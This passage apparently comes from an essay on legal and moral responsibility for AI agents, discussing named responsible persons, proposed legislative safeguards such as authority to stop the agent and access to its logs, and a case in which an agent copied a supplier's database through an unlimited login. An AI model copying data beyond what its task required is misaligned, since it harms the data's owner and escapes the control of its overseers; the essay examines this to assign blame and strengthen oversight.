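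Few employees have an engineer's bargaining power. A test operator like Vasquez could hardly make Uber turn the emergency brakes back on. A company that wants someone to sign off without interfering can ask an employee who is junior or newly hired. People who understand the risk are more likely to refuse, so those who accept may know the least about the agent.

Even someone with bargaining power may ask for things that might benefit him but wouldn't make the agent safer, such as a bonus or a promise that the company will pay his legal costs.

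Legislators could deal with this by recognizing a company's choice of responsible person only if that person had written authority to restrict and stop the agent, access to its logs, and enough time and training to use them. The law would also have to protect people who refused the role or resigned from it. A company that failed to meet these conditions would itself remain responsible for the missing precautions. A small firm might find the paperwork burdensome, but it could often name the owner, who already has most of these powers.

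### The named person and the copied database

The company should compensate the supplier, whether or not anyone there was careless, and the named person should not have to contribute.

Whether he is to blame depends on the authority and time he was given. Suppose the form gave him authority over the agent's access, the technical staff would have followed his instructions, and he had time to do the job. He could then have asked what the login allowed and had someone set a download limit. If he never asked, he neglected a duty he had accepted, and he may be more to blame than the head of research, who could reasonably have left the matter to him. Mukherjee and Chang's graph has no arrow from him to the agent because he never interacted with it. A court would have to add one for the precaution he failed to take, and could do so only after deciding that he had the duty and the power to take it.

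If he had no authority over the agent and nobody would have listened to him, signing the form doesn't make him blameworthy for failing to stop the copying. But signing may still have been wrong, because if he knew that he had no control and that his colleagues would rely on the form, he gave them a false assurance. The head of research might have asked for a download limit herself if she hadn't believed that somebody was looking after the agent's access. He would then bear some of the blame for misleading her, though less if his manager had given him the form and called it a formality.

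In that case, the company can't use the form to pass the blame to him. The form would be evidence against the managers who designed it, because it shows they knew somebody ought to be in charge of the agent and appointed someone who couldn't be.
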